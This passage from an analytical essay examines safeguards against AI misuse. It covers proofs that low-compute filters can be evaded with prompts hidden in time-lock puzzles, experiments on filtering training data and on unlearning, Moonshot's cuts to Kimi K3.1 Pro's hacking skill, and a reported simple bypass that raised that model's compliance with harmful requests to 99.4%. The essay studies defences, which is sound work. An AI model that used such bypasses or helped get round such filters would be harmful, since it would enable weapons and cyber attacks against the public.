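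*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines a different weakness: filters usually use much less computation than the models they protect. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for quickly locking a message that nobody can open without a long computation. If a puzzle takes ten seconds of computing to open, a model that spends ten seconds on the prompt can open it and follow the instructions inside. A filter that has only a tenth of a second can't open it, and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

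The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally expect this but haven't proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and doesn't have full access to the model's internals.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough for a disguised one to hide among them.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof.

The last assumption matters most. The theorem establishes that some models can't be protected by an outside filter that uses little compute, but it doesn't establish whether Fable 5 is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces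 such models.

They also prove that for any model, there is another model and some standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result applies where harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that quietly recommends dropping certain kinds of client. It is less relevant to a request for a known nerve agent, where an expert can recognise a harmful answer.

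Neither paper estimates how often a real attack would succeed or what it would cost, and neither rules out catching the attacker later from the logs. It is unclear how far Ball and colleagues' result applies to Anthropic's probe, which reads the main model's internal activity. The theorems don't contradict developers, who already concede that their filters are imperfect, but they are a problem for the officials who wanted guardrails that nobody could get around.

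### Training a model that never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can prevent a model from learning about dangerous subjects by filtering its training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter had two stages. Software searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further review. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove those that still looked dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

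Both kinds of filtered model used only the blocklist during the main phase of training, which removed about 8% of documents. They differed only in a short final phase, when one kind also used the classifier. The classifier let through nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught, which gives some idea of how much harmless science a keyword search removes.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. When the models couldn't see a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

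The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text also weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

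This attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. That dataset was fairly harmless, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise.

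The most important limit is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well. A filtered model with web search could therefore look up some of what it never learned. If a web search can find the passage, an attacker could read it without the model, but a novice might not understand it, and a capable model could explain it.

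Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, mostly prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The team also tried training on deliberately false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering.

The models were also small and not very capable. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has about 400 times as many parameters. The questions tested factual recall, not whether a model could help someone carry out a long project.

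### Filtering and unlearning in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. A long article about farming, for example, may contain one sentence about a disease. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

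The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, it was about 1/7,000 of the computing they had used. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, with a figure of about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones, though the trend would have to hold from 1.8 billion parameters to a few trillion.

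Filtering also didn't stop the models from learning to refuse, even though a model might be expected to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. After refusal training, the models with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. But they had more trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily have them answer questions about neurology and refuse those about infectious disease.

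Unlearning did much worse. Rathi and Radford tested a leading method, which trains a finished model to respond to forbidden text with something like internal noise. At first this hid the medical knowledge better than filtering did. But the unlearned 1.8-billion-parameter model regained the knowledge with one-thirteenth as many retraining tokens as the token-filtered model needed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a paper from October, cites work in which ordinary training on unrelated data restored unlearned knowledge. This is probably because unlearning blocks the usual route to the knowledge but leaves most of it in the parameters.

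The advantage of filtering whole documents is less certain. Rathi and Radford found that undoing it took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing unlearning, while O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training. The two teams used different models, safeguards and measures, so it is hard to know which result would hold for a frontier model.

A stronger method combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and added training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to an unfiltered model's level as they needed for a model that had only been filtered.

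Developers of biological models already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers then retrained it on such viruses and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Since viral genomes are widely available, a shortage of training data may be less of an obstacle for attackers here.

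The same paper describes a way to give different users different levels of access to a model's knowledge. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model, then removes that part from the public version and gives trusted users the complete one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explores a related idea, moving the knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised sections that many large models contain.

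If the removal worked, then unlike with Fable 5, even a perfect jailbreak of the public version couldn't obtain the dangerous abilities.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise facts because a model learns them from a small share of its documents. Filtering works less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking seems to fall between the two. Some of it is specific knowledge of known attacks, but much of it is understanding how programs work and where they fail, which a model learns from ordinary code and debugging.

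Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, is the best real test of this approach. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Beijing company reduced the model's offensive abilities amid growing fears of AI-assisted hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot hadn't set out to train the model to hack, but noticed that it got better at exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

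It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts produced working exploits for 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version did so for 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had reached 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

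This may understate what filtering could do, for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept anything K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning might remove more. Second, scores on the test were already close to the maximum, and by another measure the cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. I still expect that a developer that wanted a model to be really bad at hacking would have to accept noticeably worse programming.

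Biology may also be harder to filter than the small-model experiments suggest. Mythos-class models predicted how a virus's shell assembles, though they weren't explicitly trained to do so. A model that reasons this well might work out some of the filtered material from the ordinary biology that remains in its training data. None of the filtering experiments used models capable enough to test this.

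### What remains once anyone can download the model

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, logs, account bans and patches, and can train away its refusals. According to the published summary of Davies' talk on the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Kimi K3's refusals did little even before anyone removed them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

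K3.1 Pro refuses far more often, at least when people ask directly. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple reusable bypass. Moonshot can add filters to its own apps but not to copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies, the only remaining protection that takes an attacker much effort to undo is that Moonshot left some data out of training, and this made only a modest difference to the model's hacking ability.

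### How far open models trail closed ones

In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which the model's exploit could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

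K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as evidence that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help once it had initial access, although the simulation had no defenders watching. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, which reached step 11 on average.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers would have faced those safeguards, while K3's barely hindered its users, so K3 may already have been the more useful model for some criminals.

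K3 looked closer to the frontier on general tests. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's benchmarks, but not Claude Fable 5. So a small gap in coding or research doesn't guarantee an equally small gap in hacking.

Open models have not been far behind closed ones at hacking, though. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

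In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither finished the hardest. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June because of the model's hacking abilities. By the end of November, anyone with the necessary hardware could download and run a model that was about as good on these tests.

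### What restrictions cost

Data filtering takes knowledge away from honest users as well. In an extreme case, one of Rathi and Radford's models, trained with medicine filtered out, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A real developer would filter much more narrowly, but the research that could help a weapons programme overlaps with vaccine and gene-therapy research.

The benefits at stake are already substantial. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster, and that nine of 14 targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic can give a vetted laboratory access to Fable 5's biology capabilities by switching off a filter, which would not work if it had left the biology out of training.

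O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution that relies on their method's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can use documents it is given. A developer could connect the model to a library of the missing material for trusted users only. This would work better for facts than for skills that take a lot of practice.

Security teams face the same problem as biologists, because they need the exploit-writing skill that Moonshot cut to prove that a flaw is serious. According to Maier, Moonshot itself argues that open models help people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. Many of those people would never qualify for a vetted programme or wouldn't have time to apply.

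Restricting access also concentrates power in the companies that grant it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the tools used to filter bioweapons material out of training data would work equally well on political history, and that a government could use them to suppress information. Filtering public datasets could also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing. Users would find filtering harder to notice than a refusal, because a model that never learned about an event may simply give a poor answer.

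The benefit of a restriction may not last long. If a developer withholds a model for two years but open models match its capability in five months, the restriction prevents about five months of misuse at that level. For the other 19 months, attackers can use an open model while honest customers still can't use the developer's model.

Five months can still be valuable if defenders use them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare". Anthropic used the months after April for such preparation with Mythos Preview.

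A restriction might also lengthen the gap, because some developers catch up through distillation, which means training their models on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5 has a classifier to detect distillation. Vetting users should make it harder still, since it requires a very large number of answers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the open models' progress depends on distillation.

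Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If it kept to that standard, an American developer that delayed its public launch would also delay Moonshot's next release. But Moonshot made no binding promise, and other open-weight developers may not have the same policy.

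Time is less useful in biology, where there is no quick equivalent of patching software. But filtering training data seems to work better there, so open-weight developers could keep some dangerous knowledge out of their models for longer. Nearly all of them would have to do it, because an attacker needs only one capable model trained on unfiltered data.
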